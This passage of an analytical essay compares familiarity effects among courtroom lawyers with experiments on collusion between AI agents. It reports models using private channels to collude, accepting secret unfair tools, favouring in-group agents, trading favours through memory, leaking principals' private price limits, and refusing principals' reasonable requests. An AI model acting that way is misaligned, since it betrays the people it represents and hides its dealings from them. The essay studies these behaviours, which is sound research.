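| Prosecutor and defence lawyer | 55% lower | 2.7% |
| Prosecutor and judge | 56% higher | 0.8% |

Metcalfe found, as she had predicted, that a prosecutor and a judge who knew each other were more likely to get a plea. But a defence lawyer who knew the prosecutor was more likely to go to trial. She suggests that newcomers may give way to build up goodwill, while established defenders no longer feel they have to.

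Another possible explanation for this result is how she chose the cases. She included every trial but only about one guilty plea in 65. Two lawyers who had tried two cases against each other would appear in the sample both times and so count as familiar, while two who had settled thirty cases might not appear at all. Her measure of familiarity therefore picks out lawyers who had been to trial against each other, and who may well go to trial again. Metcalfe acknowledges that the sampling affected this measure, but she thinks it would make any effect harder to find.

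Prosecutors and judges who were familiar with each other looked less inclined to go to trial, even though the same problem should have made them look more inclined. That makes the result for this pair more interesting, but it was no longer statistically significant when Metcalfe weighted the cases to reflect the true proportion of trials.

Her finding on time agrees with the research on civil suits in Pennsylvania. Cases ended about 9% sooner when the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had met before, after adjusting for whether the case ended in a plea or a trial. She had no data on how sentences varied with familiarity, so her study can't show whether defendants did better or worse.

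Her interviews don't suggest that the two sides were close. A prosecutor called the public defenders "believers" and said that his office defended the public while theirs defended criminals. A defender saw a reason to stay on good terms with prosecutors, since a feud would not help her client, but some had let her down and she was wary of them.

The same prosecutor described some judges as friends. He complained that a defendant could turn down an offer, plead guilty directly to the judge and do better. In his example, the prosecutor asks for 30 years, the defence asks for probation, and the judge gives eight years. He sometimes felt he had to talk to a judge who was disrupting negotiations. The defender said she never discussed cases with judges off the record. If such talks lead judges to give harsher sentences, defendants are harmed by a relationship that their own lawyers have no part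 in. This could do as much harm as collusion between delegates, though it is not the same thing, because a judge doesn't act for either side.

In *Courtroom Workgroups*, Heumann, Kavin and Chugh (2021) surveyed this literature and interviewed a dozen people who work in state and federal courts. They warn that researchers who become too attached to the idea of the workgroup may neglect other explanations of how cases end. Two of the most important are how lawyers are paid and how many clients they have.

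### The same lawyer on different pay

A full-time public defender usually knows everyone in the courthouse, earns a salary and has too many cases, so if her clients do badly, any of the three could be the reason. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2021) separates pay from familiarity by looking at private lawyers in a large Texas jurisdiction. Many of them took some clients who paid them directly and others whom the court assigned to them. The lawyer knew the same judges and prosecutors in both kinds of case.

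Defendants with assigned lawyers were more likely to be found guilty and go to jail or prison than those who hired their own. Agan and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the cases and to the same lawyers getting worse results in assigned cases, and less to bad lawyers choosing assigned work. Familiarity can't explain why a lawyer does worse for one client than for another in the same courthouse. Pay might explain it, but clients who can afford a lawyer may also find it easier to make bail, look for witnesses or keep calling their lawyer.

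Some courts pay assigned lawyers a flat fee for each case. If the fee is $600, a lawyer who settles in four hours earns $150 an hour, and one who spends 40 hours on a trial earns $15 an hour. After a switch to flat fees, lawyers for poor defendants reported spending 11% fewer hours on these cases and finished them 25% sooner. They were also 36% more likely to end a case on the day they first met the client, and guilty pleas increased. The mix of lawyers doing the work did not appear to change significantly, so the most likely explanation is that they put in less effort. This is the clearest evidence here that changing lawyers' pay changes outcomes, and lawyers need no understanding with the prosecutor to respond this way.

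### Public defenders against appointed lawyers

If being close to the court makes lawyers betray their clients, public defenders should be among the worst offenders. Philadelphia provided an unusually good test of this because it randomly assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer. The court appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares the two groups.

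Compared with appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62% and their expected time in prison by 24%. Defendants in the two groups were found guilty on similar numbers of charges overall, so much of the benefit seems to have come from convictions for less serious crimes instead of murder. The article discloses that Anderson worked for Philadelphia's public defender association from 1996 to 2004, but the random assignment makes it hard for a researcher's sympathies to produce a result like this.

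In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov found something similar in San Francisco, where cases with several defendants often had both kinds of lawyer. He compared people accused in the same case, and argues that it was close to random which of them got the public defender. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of familiarity, because an appointed lawyer may also be in the same courthouse every week. The two kinds of lawyer also differ in pay, training and access to investigators. But these results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Blumberg's charge. If public defenders' ties to the court do harm their clients, something else about their offices more than makes up for it, at least compared with the appointed lawyers in these two cities.

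Defendants often disagree. Those who spoke to Stemen and colleagues thought private lawyers served them better and public defenders had too little time. They may be right about lawyers whom defendants hire themselves, since the Philadelphia and San Francisco studies compared public defenders only with court-appointed lawyers.

In Metcalfe's data, a typical case that ended in a plea took about 16 weeks from arrest. By a rough estimate, a lawyer with 85 such cases open at once would have to finish about five a week, which leaves seven or eight hours for each, including time in court. A week-long trial would use up the time for five other clients. None of these studies changed caseloads while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much of the harm to clients comes from overwork.

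In 330 online hearings in New Jersey about whether to keep defendants in jail before trial, the court handled cases more efficiently when a public defender appeared, but speed did not seem to affect its decisions. Neither the type of lawyer nor similarities of race and gender among the judge and lawyers affected who went to jail. These hearings are brief and come long before most plea bargains, and the researchers did not measure how well the participants knew each other.

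Defence lawyers can also become less loyal to their clients without being offered a favour or a fee, if they come to share the prosecutors' view of those clients. In *Crook County*, a study of Chicago's criminal courts, defence lawyers admit that they see most of their clients as undeserving, and use this to justify doing less for them.

### What a regular knows, and what she can threaten

Nardulli found no consistent advantage for regulars' clients in plea bargains, although a lawyer who knows the going rate should be able to help a defendant. If the prosecutor offers Evan 12 months, an inexperienced lawyer may think it a fair deal, while a regular knows that others get eight and can ask for the same. She may also know which judge is lenient with burglars. One reason for the lack of a consistent advantage may be that prosecutors offer outsiders the going rate too, since it is meant to avoid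 haggling over every case.

The going rate suits a defendant whose case is ordinary. But if Evan took the tools because he honestly believed they were his, eight months is far too much, and a lawyer who thinks in terms of normal burglaries may not find out what he believed. Formula pricing of injury claims has the same weakness.

Clients may trust a lawyer more than they should if she is familiar with the others in the courtroom. In *The Impact of the Defense Attorney on Plea Decision-Making*, Suiter and Metcalfe (2024) asked a national sample of people to imagine facing a plea offer, and varied the description of their lawyer. Participants rated the lawyer as more qualified if she knew the others there, and that rating influenced whether they accepted the offer. Such trust is useful to clients if the lawyer's advice is good, but it would also help a lawyer of the kind Blumberg described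 persuade them to accept a bad deal.

A lawyer usually needs a believable threat of going to trial to get a sentence below the going rate. Suppose the evidence against Evan is weak, with only a 20% chance of conviction. If he is free on bail, his expected sentence at trial is 4.8 months, so a lawyer who is ready to try the case can refuse any offer above about five months. But if the prosecutor knows that the lawyer hasn't tried a case in years, the prosecutor can keep asking for eight. Grodensky lists holding out for trial first among five strategies that public defenders use to influence plea bargains, and notes that the lawyer's reputation and the defendant's constraints affect how much power the defence has.

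A defense lawyer who builds a reputation for going to trial puts some clients at risk of longer sentences for the benefit of others. A client with an even chance of conviction might face 24 months if he lost at trial and eight if he pleaded guilty. Going to trial would add four months to his sentence on average. If it made prosecutors take the lawyer more seriously, and each of her next 20 clients got half a month less as a result, those clients would serve ten fewer months in total. But she can't properly ask the first client to take that risk for people he has never met. If she gives each client the advice that is best for him, prosecutors may not believe she will go to trial, and all her clients will get worse offers.

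Defendants would have more power if they could act together. One private lawyer in Milwaukee estimated that trials had fallen to about 3% of cases, from 30–40% in the 1960s and 1970s. If a court has time for three trials per hundred cases and six defendants demand a trial, the prosecutor must offer better deals or drop some cases. But each defendant who refuses to plead guilty risks the trial penalty alone, while his refusal helps the others get better offers.

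### Changing who works together

None of these studies measured what happens when a court rotates its judges. There is some evidence from staff turnover, but it is hard to interpret. Both counties that Stemen and colleagues studied had lost many staff, and some lawyers thought this made plea offers less consistent. A newcomer who doesn't know the going rate might offer Evan six months or twelve. If rotation has the same effect, it could break up cosy relationships but also make a defendant's sentence depend more on luck.

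Heumann and colleagues think elections that bring in a new chief prosecutor could provide a useful test of how changes in the workgroup affect outcomes. St. Louis County elected Wesley Bell, who took office in 2019. The share of charged cases that ended in guilty pleas fell from 83% in 2016 to 75% in 2019, and dismissals rose to 19% during his first year. But the share of guilty pleas also fell in Milwaukee County, from 66% to 60%, although the chief prosecutor there did not change. Bell's office also wanted to send more people with drug problems to treatment programmes, so any effect he had could have come from that policy and not from new relationships in the courtroom. Grodensky found that prosecutors under a reforming chief in North Carolina reduced punishment mainly by dismissing weak and minor cases before any bargaining began.

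New rules can change a court less than new people do. The National Institute of Justice says courts have adapted to sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences by choosing which cases to apply them to. Prosecutors usually do this through the charges they file, and the results tend to reflect the court's existing norms. If a rule required Evan's judge to impose two years for burglary, the lawyers might just call his offence something other than burglary.

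Before the pandemic, lawyers in Milwaukee and St. Louis Counties were used to bargaining face to face. From the spring of 2020, they negotiated mostly by email, and informal conversations became rare. Some defence lawyers thought their clients suffered because nobody could explain the details of a case, while others found the discussions more efficient. The courts were also closed or short of time for much of this period, so nobody could tell how the loss of contact affected sentences.

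A better test may have been available in the Florida courthouse that Metcalfe studied. One defender there had at first worked with a single prosecutor, but by the time of the interview the office had begun to pair defenders and prosecutors at random. Metcalfe did not examine the effects of that change. A researcher could compare dismissals and sentences before and after it with those in a similar office that kept fixed pairs, and estimate what defendants gain or lose when their lawyer faces the same prosecutor every week.

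## Experiments on collusion between AI agents

To study how familiarity between lawyers affects their clients, a researcher has to wait for a courthouse to change who works with whom. With AI agents, she could run the same negotiation twice, once between agents that remember earlier dealings and once between agents that don't. She would have to give each agent its own principal and record how both principals fared. None of the experiments described here did all of this. In a few, the agents had separate principals, and in others they had a shared past, but most research on collusion between AI agents is about harm to rivals, customers or the operator of the whole system.

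### What counts as collusion

The best-known results concern prices. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied price-setting by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hadfield and Koh cite this study and earlier experiments on simpler learning programs as evidence that independent AI agents that set prices repeatedly can keep them above the competitive level. The higher prices hurt customers but raise profits for the firms that own the agents, so each agent is serving its principal.

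Agents can charge high prices without rewarding each other for restraint. One explanation Hadfield and Koh discuss is that the simpler programs try too few alternatives, so they may never learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

More recent research uses broader definitions. For Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, agents collude when some of them coordinate in a way that pulls a cooperative system away from its intended goal. If F measures how well the system meets that goal, a group colludes when

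F(normal operation) − F(with the group's choices) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a threshold above zero. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, use an earlier definition in which the colluders' payoffs rise and everyone else's fall.

Neither definition requires an agent to betray anyone it represents. Zeng and Rudzicz's definition would even exclude the case that matters most to Ann. Suppose her agent's payoff is the price she gets, and it gives away $10,000 to please Bill's agent. Her agent's payoff has fallen, so the definition doesn't apply.

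### A private channel between teammates

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models on tasks in which a team of agents shared one goal, such as assigning software jobs or moving patients between hospitals. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. The agents talked for several rounds, and then each made its own choices. In the main experiment, two agents also had a private channel, although they still had instructions to pursue the team's goal.

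To see who gained, the researchers compared each agent's reward with the most it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If the pair fell short of that maximum by 2 points on average and the rest of the team by 6, the pair had an advantage of 4 points.

The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models. When the researchers also told the pair to maximise their combined reward, the advantage increased in 15. If the channel made no difference, each model would have about an even chance of showing an increase, so 11 or more of the 19 would show one about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. The counts suggest that models can collude when instructed to, but the counts alone are weak evidence that models do so without instruction.

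The private messages show a similar pattern. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated how collusive the conversations looked on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating rose by at least one point for two models without the instruction and for 15 with it. In one pair without the instruction, an agent suggested picking different tasks to cover more ground, as a good teammate would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra chance to talk.

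Any loss fell on the rest of the team and on whoever runs the system. No agent had a principal of its own, and the tasks left out the effects of long-term memory. In one variation, the researchers had colluding agents present their actions as favours to others and then ask for something in return. Some form of persuasion usually helped the colluders, but in the worst case this tactic raised their shortfall about 2.8-fold, because they all went after the same attractive task.

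Nakamura and colleagues also mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents coordinated, but those agents were not delegates of different principals. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) studied how agents with a hidden role find each other on a shared channel, but they had assigned the roles themselves, and these agents had no separate principals either.

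### Secret help in competitive games

Zeng and Rudzicz offered 12 models an unfair advantage in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples but also have to keep a river clean, or the apples stop growing. Each agent played for its own score. The advantage was either a private channel with a partner or secret hints for the two of them, and Zeng and Rudzicz said openly that it would be unfair to the other players.

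Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but their responses depended heavily on the wording of the offer.

| Offer | Accepted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accepted by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Private channel, described neutrally | 100% | 58% |
| Secret hints, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
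| Secret hints, described neutrally | 49% | 90% |
| Fair tools open to every player | 0% | 100% |

Claude refused the fair tools too, so its refusals may have had little to do with unfairness. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the offer when the researchers called it unfair but accepted it when they described it neutrally. The neutral description leaves out the warning, so a model that accepted may not have realized the tool was unfair.

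The stated goal also affected some models. The original instructions told agents to maximise their survival and points. Without that sentence, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, and DeepSeek-R1 24% of the time. The eight models with freely available weights accepted or refused as before.

An agent that accepts an offer can collude only if a partner also agrees. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude as their partner for the hints, and Claude refused, so only 3% and 5% of their offers led to an alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz studied how allies behave only in four small models from 2024. Allies coordinated against the other players and built up lasting leads, but the secret hints included instructions to coordinate, for example by not challenging a partner's bluffs. The private channel is better evidence because the agents wrote the messages themselves.

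In Liar's Bar, an agent that doesn't challenge a partner's bluff gives up a chance to knock out a rival, much as Ann's negotiator gives up a chance to push Bill higher. But the alliance in Liar's Bar is meant to raise the agent's own score. If the agent were playing for a person, she would usually gain from the alliance at the other players' expense. She might be ashamed of how the agent won, but it would not have been disloyal to her.

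### AI agents that buy and sell for different people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop on behalf of invented customers who want Mexican food or a building contractor, and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents came close to the best possible results when the search tool worked perfectly, but every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did.

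A customer loses if her agent orders from the first restaurant to answer when a better one would have answered a minute later. But the agent isn't returning a favor, and it would have ordered from any other restaurant that answered first. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may wait longer.

Real people had something at stake in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted the agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

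Anthropic ran this market alongside three others that were only for research. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. On average, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were large, since the median price was $12. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them.

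Ann would have the same trouble noticing a bad bargain, whatever caused it. The people with Haiku lost money because their agent was less skilled, and Anthropic reports no sign that the agent deliberately conceded to anyone. The experiment varied the model but not how often two agents met. Sixty-nine agents form 2,346 possible pairs, so if they had traded at random, only about seven of the 186 deals would have been between agents that had already traded with each other.

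Some of the employees wanted their agents to bargain gently. One said he would be trading with coworkers and didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. He would see them again long after the market closed, so an agent that gave up a few dollars to keep them happy was doing what he asked. A researcher who looked only at the prices might mistake this for collusion.

### Losses without a partner

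AI agents can also harm their own principals when they have no relationship with the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations in which a counterparty pressures an agent briefed by its principal. In the paper's illustration, a car's owner asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep the lower figure secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals it, then agrees to $11,500 and adds that the owner seems keen to sell.

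Nine of the models harmed the principal in at most about 20% of conversations, and three did so in more than half. But those three did harm almost entirely by refusing the principal's own reasonable requests. Agents in the better group revealed a secret fact in 12% of conversations on the original test cases and 18% on new ones. They revealed a private limit, such as the lowest acceptable price, in 2% of conversations on the original cases and 9% on the new ones.

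Li and Shi attribute these failures to training that rewards a model for deferring to whoever it is talking to. As in one-sided self-dealing, only one agent fails, but the agent in the car sale gains nothing by it and doesn't need to have met the buyer before. Li works for Pine AI, which has an interest in the problem because it sells agents that negotiate bills by phone.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested agents that schedule meetings or buy products for a user. According to Microsoft, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all of these tasks but often got much worse results for the user than they could have. Telling the agents to act in the user's best interest helped but didn't solve the problem. If two agents that had worked together for months produced such results, a researcher would have to show that they did better for their users as strangers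 before blaming the relationship.

A test's definition of loyalty can also hide soft bargaining. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) bases its definition on the law of agency and counts an agent as loyal if it never commits its principal to terms worse than her current limit. Suppose Ann would accept $291,000 for her house and Bill would pay $300,000. If Ann's agent sells it to him for $291,000, the agent passes the loyalty test, although Bill would have paid $9,000 more. The benchmark reports the principal's gain separately, and a researcher would have to look there for favours.

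An agent that appears to give in too easily may be getting its principal a better result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied agents that bargain for buyers and sellers in a supply chain. The researchers gave each agent a patience score, with higher numbers meaning more willingness to wait. When the seller made the first offer, buyers whose true patience was 0.9 did best if their agents bargained as if it were 0.7. Someone who knew only the buyer's true patience might think the agent was serving the buyer badly.

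### Agents that remember earlier dealings

In a few experiments, the same agents meet more than once. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent runs an online business for a simulated year and bargains repeatedly with the same suppliers. The suppliers' instructions include their earlier deals, but the agent has a record of past prices only if it keeps one. The benchmark tests whether the agent uses past prices to get a better deal. It isn't designed to detect favours, and a fixed rule stops suppliers from selling below a minimum price, which limits how far a supplier could favour the agent at its owner's expense.

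In *Diagon* (2026), AI agents hired each other for jobs in a simulated labour market. They formed regular trading pairs far more often than by chance, and agents with a good record of paying tended to end up richer. Regular partners can protect each other from being cheated, so this looks like cooperation that helps both sides. The result shows that AI agents will seek out familiar counterparts without being told to. Testing whether they would do so at a client's expense would require clients whose gains and losses a researcher could measure.

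*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on memory. Chen divided eight agents into two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded what each agent had given and received, and from whom. Chen then asked each agent to make a series of single decisions, sometimes with the log and sometimes without it.

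The table gives results for six of the 18 models. Each figure is how many points, out of ten, the group name or the log added to the gap between what an agent gave its own group and what it gave the other.

| Model | Name only, agent can't keep points | Name only, agent can keep points | Added by the log, agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
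| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The payoffs make a large difference. If an agent can't keep any points, it loses nothing by being generous to its own group, and the name alone produces strong favouritism in most models. When the agent can keep points, that effect shrinks and the log matters more. Experiments in which agents lose nothing by doing favours may therefore exaggerate how readily they favour each other.

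The log increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. Each test was a single decision, so the agents could expect nothing in return, and they also favoured strangers who shared their group's name. When Chen replaced the log with an invented one in which agents treated both groups equally, the favouritism nearly disappeared. When the invented log showed members of their own group favouring the other group, the agents favoured the other group too. They seem to have copied what they saw, which is closer to a shared habit than to an exchange of favours.

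Chen also had agents choose between a member of their own group who had been stingy and a member of the other group who had been generous. In 11 of the 15 models, the agents favoured the generous outsider. Rewarding generosity from the other side is one of the traits delegates would need to collude. But these agents were giving away their own points, and they might behave differently with points that belonged to a principal who had told them to get as many as possible.

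Some of these results depend on the wording of the instructions. When Chen rewrote them in plain prose, the effect of the log on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. In the nine stronger models that showed the effect, it persisted across all four versions of the wording. Unlike older models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 split their points evenly whatever had happened in the ten rounds, so tests of last year's models alone would have been misleading about these two. However, Astra did show strong favouritism when Chen gave it an invented log in which the groups had turned against each other.

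### Copies of the same model

Two AI agents can be copies of the same model even if they work for people who have never met. A model might treat a copy of itself better than it treats other models, but the evidence is mixed.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models adopt a majority's answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about who was in the majority, and 16.4% of the time when the majority came from their own model family. Ten of the 12 models showed an increase, but a difference of that size could still be due to chance. The paper also measured only whether models adopt others' answers, which is different from giving them money.

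*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a game in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot. Some models were told they were playing against themselves, and others that they were playing against "another AI agent". Models instructed to pursue the common good mostly contributed less when told they were facing themselves, while models with selfish instructions mostly contributed more. The pattern became less clear when the instructions were reworded. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, are now well out of date. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate less when their instructions name each other's model family. This doesn't rule out favouritism, since overall cooperation could fall even if agents favoured their own family.

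In Project Deal, the average price was $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus and $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku. Opus may have charged copies of itself less, but Haiku may also have bargained poorly, or the two averages could cover different goods. Separating favoritism from bargaining skill would require two models from different families that bargain equally well.

In one sale, an agent responded warmly to a copy of itself. An employee called Mikaela had told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5. It offered $3 for another employee's 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that they were a gift for Claude. The seller's agent replied that it felt "cosmically correct" for them to go to "a fellow Claude". Anthropic doesn't report the lowest price the seller would have taken, so it's unclear whether the agent's enthusiasm cost the seller money.

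## Which mechanisms carry over to AI delegates

For now, the human cases are the best guide to what could go wrong with AI delegates, but they are useful only where the conditions that sustain a mechanism among people also exist among AI systems.

| Human case | Who meets repeatedly | Delegate's marginal stake | What the client can check | Cost of not cooperating | Evidence that clients lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
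| Agents selling clients' homes | Nobody needs to | About 1.5% | The price, but not what waiting would have brought | None | Disputed, with estimates from about 1% to 4% of the price |
| Agents who often deal with each other | Two agents, or colleagues at one firm | About 1.5%, or 3% if one agent handles both sides | The price, but not what was said between the agents | Fewer tips and slower replies | Little in ordinary sales, 2–3% on foreclosed homes, mixed for dual agency |
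| Buyers' agents who avoid low commissions | All the brokers in a town | Below zero, since the agent earns more if the buyer pays more | Not the homes the agent left out | Other brokers may avoid a discounter's listings | Fairly strong for slower sales, weak for punishment |
| Opposing lawyers in civil suits | Two lawyers, or a law firm and an insurer | Zero if paid by the hour, about a third on a contingent fee | Very little, as few clients have a second case to compare | A harder fight over documents next time | Familiar lawyers settle sooner, but who gains is unclear |
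| Lead lawyers in mass suits | Lead lawyers and defence firms | For example 4% in one suit and 9% in another, plus fees from their own clients | Almost nothing, though a judge may check | Loss of posts and paid work in later suits | Suggestive, with no newcomers to compare |
| Prosecutors and defence lawyers | Both lawyers and the judge, almost daily | Zero | The offer, but not what a challenge would have achieved | Perhaps worse offers for later clients | No consistent harm from familiarity, stronger evidence that flat fees reduce effort |

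Several of the clearest effects in the table come from how people are paid, and they don't require two delegates to know each other. The AI equivalent of pay therefore deserves at least as much attention as memory.

### Rewards instead of commissions

A real estate agent with a 1.5% stake in the sale price has a reason to sell too early only because holding out means more work for her. If another week of selling took no work, even a tiny share of a higher price would be reason enough to wait. An AI delegate has no free time to lose, so if its developer trained it only on the client's gain, it should hold out for a better price however small the reward was.

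Problems can arise when training also rewards something else, such as closing deals. That reward is the nearest counterpart to a low commission, and a developer might well choose it because deals are easier to count than to judge. Suppose Ann would sell for as little as $291,000 and Bill has offered $295,000. If she holds out, she has a 70% chance of getting $300,000 and a 30% chance that Bill walks away. Measured from her minimum, Ann gains $4,000 by accepting and an average of $6,300 by holding out (70% of $9,000).

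Now suppose the developer trained Ann's delegate on a score of one point for every $1,000 above the client's minimum, plus 20 points for any deal. Accepting scores 24 points. Holding out scores 29 points 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, or 20.3 on average. The delegate wouldn't calculate this during the sale, but training would have favoured habits that score well, which here means accepting. Ann ends up $2,300 worse off on average than if the delegate had held out.

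This mechanism exists only if a developer builds it in, though a tendency to please whoever is speaking could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. To test for this effect, a researcher could give Ann's delegate a firm offer of $297,000 from somebody else and see whether it still accepts Bill's $295,000. The test can use delegates that have never dealt with each other, so favours between them wouldn't explain a bad choice.

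The pressure to close many cases carries over less directly. A public defender with 85 clients has to take hours from one to give them to another, whereas a company can run a separate copy of an AI delegate for every client. But computing costs money. Suppose a company charges Ann a flat $20 to sell her house, and another hundred messages would cost $2 in computing and win her $1,000 more. The company would lose $2 by letting the delegate continue, so it has the same reason to stop early as a lawyer on a flat fee.

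A company that charges a fixed price and pays for the computing itself has an incentive to limit how much its delegates negotiate. If this harmed clients, they would get worse deals after the company reduced the number of messages a delegate could send. Competition might limit the harm, since a company whose clients got $1,000 more could advertise this, but only if someone could measure the difference.

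### What the client doesn't see

The client's lack of information carries over to AI delegates by default. A real estate agent can give a seller poor advice because the seller doesn't know what other buyers would have paid. The seller would know even less if an AI delegate compared hundreds of offers overnight and showed her only the final price. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people represented by the weaker model got worse prices but didn't rate their deals as less fair.

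Small deals make checking harder still. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine a novelist whose AI delegate sells licences to use her books. An AI company's system asks for access, the two systems negotiate in a split second, and the company might pay $0.10. Delegates are attractive here because such a deal is too small to be worth a person's time to negotiate, but that also makes it too small for the novelist to check. If each licence should have sold for $0.12, she loses only $0.02 per licence but $2,000 over 100,000 of them.

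Software can store every message and offer, which gives AI delegates a great advantage here. Ann couldn't learn from the stored conversation alone what harder bargaining would have gotten her, but she might by rerunning the same deal with a different delegate.

In Chicago, real estate agents sold their own homes at a larger premium over clients' homes on streets where houses varied more and clients had less information about what their homes were worth. A similar test of AI delegates would give some clients an independent valuation, hidden from their delegates, before they approved a deal. If those clients got better prices, that would suggest that delegates had relied on the other clients not knowing what a deal was worth.

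### Memory and favours

People who work in the same courthouse remember each other without trying, but a language model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless software supplies it. Whether AI delegates can act as repeat players therefore depends on how they are designed. Companies have good reasons to add memory, since few clients want to explain their preferences again each time.

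*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) found that memory can be enough for AI agents to start trading favours. Five agents shared one computer while working on separate programming tasks, each with its own deadline and budget. In each round they bid for time on the computer, could send private messages, and voted on the order. Other models then classified what the agents said and did. The table gives the share of rounds with each behaviour for agents running GLM-5.3.

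| Behaviour | Memory lasts across rounds | Memory lasts one round |
|---|---|---|
| Returning or promising favours | 18% | 0% |
| Forming coalitions | 27% | 0% |
| Giving up a better option for a coalition | 6% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 6% | 0% |

One agent said it would keep an earlier promise because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another accepted a worse place in the queue to build goodwill for a later round when it would need the computer more.

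Neither choice was necessarily disloyal. An agent that gives up its place in the morning and gets a better one in the afternoon may finish its own task sooner. An insurance company does the same when it concedes one case to gain on another. The trade would be disloyal to a client only if the morning and afternoon tasks belonged to different people. Kumar and colleagues did not set up the experiment that way and have not established whether the arrangements helped or harmed the agents' work. Some of the coalitions later collapsed into bidding wars.

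These behaviours appeared mainly in four large recent models, including Claude Opus 5, and hardly at all in smaller or older ones. The newest models in Chen's experiment showed almost no favouritism. This may be because those agents could expect nothing in return, whereas the programming agents would need the computer again within minutes.

Whether a delegate with memory has a reason to trade favours depends on how its developer trains it. If the developer scores each sale only on the result for that sale's client, the delegate gets no credit for a concession that helps a later client. But if the developer scores the delegate on its total results for many clients, training could favour sacrificing $5,000 of one client's money to win $8,000 for the next. The delegate might then have excellent average results despite the first client's loss.

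### Ratings and refusals

Brokers can shun a discounter because they need each other to complete sales and can see who has cut prices. Public ratings could let AI delegates do the same, but somebody would have to build them. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the systems of identity and registration that make people's records reliable, and might be able to erase or falsify their histories. Shunning would therefore be hard to keep up across the open internet, but easier in a single marketplace that gave every delegate a permanent account.

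The effect of ratings depends on who gives them. Ann may give her own delegate a low rating for bargaining too softly, if she notices, while Bill's delegate may give it a low rating for bargaining too hard. If a marketplace shows buyers the highest-rated delegates first, and the ratings come from buyers' delegates, a seller's delegate like Ann's has a reason to go easy on Bill even if it never meets his delegate again.

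Ratings for honesty, unlike ratings for toughness, benefit everybody because they show which delegates break agreements or fail to pay. Buyers' delegates that avoid only those with a record of broken promises are protecting their clients. To test whether they also punish toughness, a researcher could offer them identical houses from two sellers, one of whose delegates has a record of tough but honest bargaining. If buyers' delegates avoided that seller even when the price was $5,000 lower, they would be punishing toughness at their clients' expense.

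Agents may also exclude others when there are no ratings. Agents running on three of the models that Kumar and colleagues tested favoured a coalition partner over an agent with a similar claim in 2–6% of rounds.

### One company behind both delegates

A brokerage firm that represents both the buyer and the seller may pay its agents a bonus for keeping the sale in-house. In a mass suit, the defendant can agree to a higher fee for the lawyers on the other side. The AI counterpart is a company that supplies both delegates. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), agents that deal with each other already often run on the same family of models, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones.

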